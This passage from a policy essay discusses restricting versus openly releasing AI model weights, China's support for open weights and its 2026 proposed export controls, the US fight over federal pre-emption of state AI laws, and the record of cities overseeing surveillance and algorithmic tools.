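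Supporters of resilience can answer that restriction may also raise p, because defenders lose access to the same tools. If restriction cut the number of attempts from 100 to 20 but raised p to 5%, the chance of at least one success would be 64%, slightly higher than before. These numbers are invented, and the disagreement is largely about the real ones. Defenders can repair a software flaw within days of finding it, so access to good models may help them a great deal. Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute, so relying on defence is riskier against a pathogen. But an attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill, so n is much smaller than the number of people who download a model.

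The reply is therefore strong for rare, severe harms that defenders can't quickly contain, but weak for fraud and ordinary mistakes. It supports deciding before release whether to publish a model's weights. Once they are published, most of the remaining protection comes from resilience.

Policymakers may have another reason to prefer restriction. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht thinks that governments usually let a technology decentralise only when they fail to see its importance in time. His example is the US government's mostly unsuccessful attempt to regain control over ICANN, the internet's governing body. He expects decentralised AI to face more resistance because governments already know that AI matters and security officials won't want to risk falling behind a rival. He bases this on experience of politics and one historical example, not data, and his prediction fits Beijing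 less well than one might expect.

### Open weights in a centralised state

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued in an internal memo that security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, and that frontier AI should stay open to everyone. The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* points out that the company profits from openness, since its models spread worldwide because they are free. Zhipu has been more cautious in practice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that Zhipu released the weights later in August, after a security review and warnings to organisations about flaws in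 their systems, so the temporary restriction gave defenders time to prepare.

China's rulers have supported open weights for reasons that have little to do with Tang's argument. Cheung and Wang list several:

- Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. DeepSeek's founder put it at 5% of the American total. Publishing a model lets programmers all over the world improve it for free.
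- Makers of Chinese AI chips can adapt them to a published model, which makes the country less dependent on Nvidia.
- Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run the model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut them off.
- Countries that build on Chinese models may also accept Chinese technical standards.

Several of these reasons are about control. When a government lets a company publish a model's weights, it gives up control over foreign users, but foreign companies and governments also find it harder to control that government. Chinese chatbot providers must still follow the state's testing rules when they use open-weight models. A strong wish for control can therefore lead a government to support open models, much as it led some autocracies to expand the internet.

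That support weakened as the models improved. In October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models trained on "important data" that have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and other open-source exports would follow a simpler procedure. The list was still a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies had to start registering such exports immediately. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

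Ding and Anderson reported that by mid-November Alibaba had launched its latest flagship model without publishing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their new models' hacking abilities before release. The companies may have done this because of the proposed rules or the danger or, in Alibaba's case, to sell more access to its own service.

The ministry gave misuse as its reason, including attacks on infrastructure by criminals or other groups. Ding and Anderson also report that CrowdStrike's security researchers had found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But a state-affiliated account said the controls would cover only transfers of the technology itself, not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app. That distinction fits both explanations, because a company that hosts its model can watch for criminals and cut them off,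 and also keeps a valuable asset at home. The timing doesn't help to tell the explanations apart, because a model that gets better at hacking becomes both more dangerous and more valuable.

### The US government against state AI laws

In the United States, the dispute over local safeguards has mostly been about law. *Pre-emption* means that federal law overrides state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress. His order, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the administration several ways to put pressure on states:

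- A task force in the Justice Department would do nothing but challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states on the list would lose some federal broadband money.
- Two federal agencies would look for grounds to override state laws on AI reporting and on what models may say.
- White House advisers would draft a bill for Congress to pre-empt conflicting laws, leaving alone those on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI.

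An executive order can't repeal a state law, so most of these measures work by making state laws harder to pass or keep. In February, for example, the White House told the majority leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill, HB 286. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. It had passed a House committee unopposed, but it died in the Senate.

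Colorado replaced its 2024 act against "algorithmic discrimination" before any court ruled on it. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block the act. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the case in April and that its civil rights chief accused the state of forcing "woke DEI ideology" on AI companies. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a later agreement not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had considered the company's request. In May, the governor signed a weaker replacement based on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements.

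ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the industry's objections, and Illinois passed its audit requirement in July. Republican states also resisted. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked a court in September to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails.

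In Congress, the debate shifted in the states' favour. A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, by the same two members, was narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers only in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for federal safety testing without any pre-emption of state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

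The Democrats then won both houses in November's elections. Trahan began to rewrite the bill as what lawyers call a *floor*, which would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. She may do this without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Someone, probably the courts, would have to decide which of two differently designed laws protects people more. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, an industry representative, a privacy advocate and the author of the Utah bill all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

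### What the pre-emption fight says about control

The industry's main argument for pre-emption is cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. The group also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. Its simpler argument that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow is reasonable, and the expense would probably be hardest on small companies.

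The White House seems to have objected to the Utah bill's requirements for safety plans and incident reports themselves, or feared that other states would copy them with variations. Cost doesn't explain its letter very well. No federal law required such plans or reports, so the bill couldn't have conflicted with a national standard, and the White House could have offered to support the same duties nationally. In Colorado, the Justice Department explicitly objected to the law's content.

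A wish for federal control explains only part of what the administration did. It wanted the power to decide what states could do, but had little interest in using that power to test or restrict AI companies until the hacking scare of 2026. Blocking a state's reporting rule in the meantime leaves the developer to decide what it reports. Pre-emption can therefore give companies practical control even as formal authority moves to Washington. The order also left several subjects to the states, which an administration seeking complete control wouldn't have done.

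State officials have their own interest in power. The attorneys general who asked for federal testing also asked to keep their authority to enforce the rules, and Illinois overrides its own cities' AI rules. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, gave a more convincing reason to divide the work. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online. The arithmetic of unprotected copies suggests a similar division, since a state can protect its residents from a local fraud but not from an epidemic that starts elsewhere.

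### Do cities carry out their own rules?

Cities regulated surveillance technology before they regulated AI, so their record gives some idea of how local oversight works in practice. Since 2016, some American cities and counties have passed ordinances that require the police and other departments to disclose this technology. Typically, a department must describe the tool and its intended use, let the public comment and get the council's approval.

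*Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), by Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft, examines Seattle's 2017 ordinance and compares it with those of five other cities. Seattle described its tools and invited comment, but in some notable cases officials didn't recognise that a technology they were reviewing relied on algorithms or machine learning. If staff don't know that a system makes predictions, the council can't ask about its error rate.

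A city's rules also don't bind police forces elsewhere. In 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that police officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other forces to run facial recognition searches for them, although both cities had restricted police use of the technology. The restrictions had some effect, because officers had to ask someone else for each search, but they could get round them if a colleague in another force was willing to help.

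*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares 30 cases of AI use at different levels of government. Federal agencies mostly used AI for surveillance and enforcement, while cities tended to use it for everyday services. Dedyaev's review of earlier research describes local accountability as often informal and inconsistent, because cities have few specialists and depend on private suppliers. He chose the cases to show patterns, not to represent all government use, so we can't use them to estimate how common poor oversight is.

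None of this work measures how often a council rejected or changed a purchase because of what it learned, which would be the best sign that oversight was more than paperwork. These findings and New York's hiring law, which hardly any employers visibly followed, suggest that local rules often fail for lack of staff and expertise. That gives state or federal officials some reason to doubt that cities can supervise AI, although better funding might fix the problem without taking the power away from cities.
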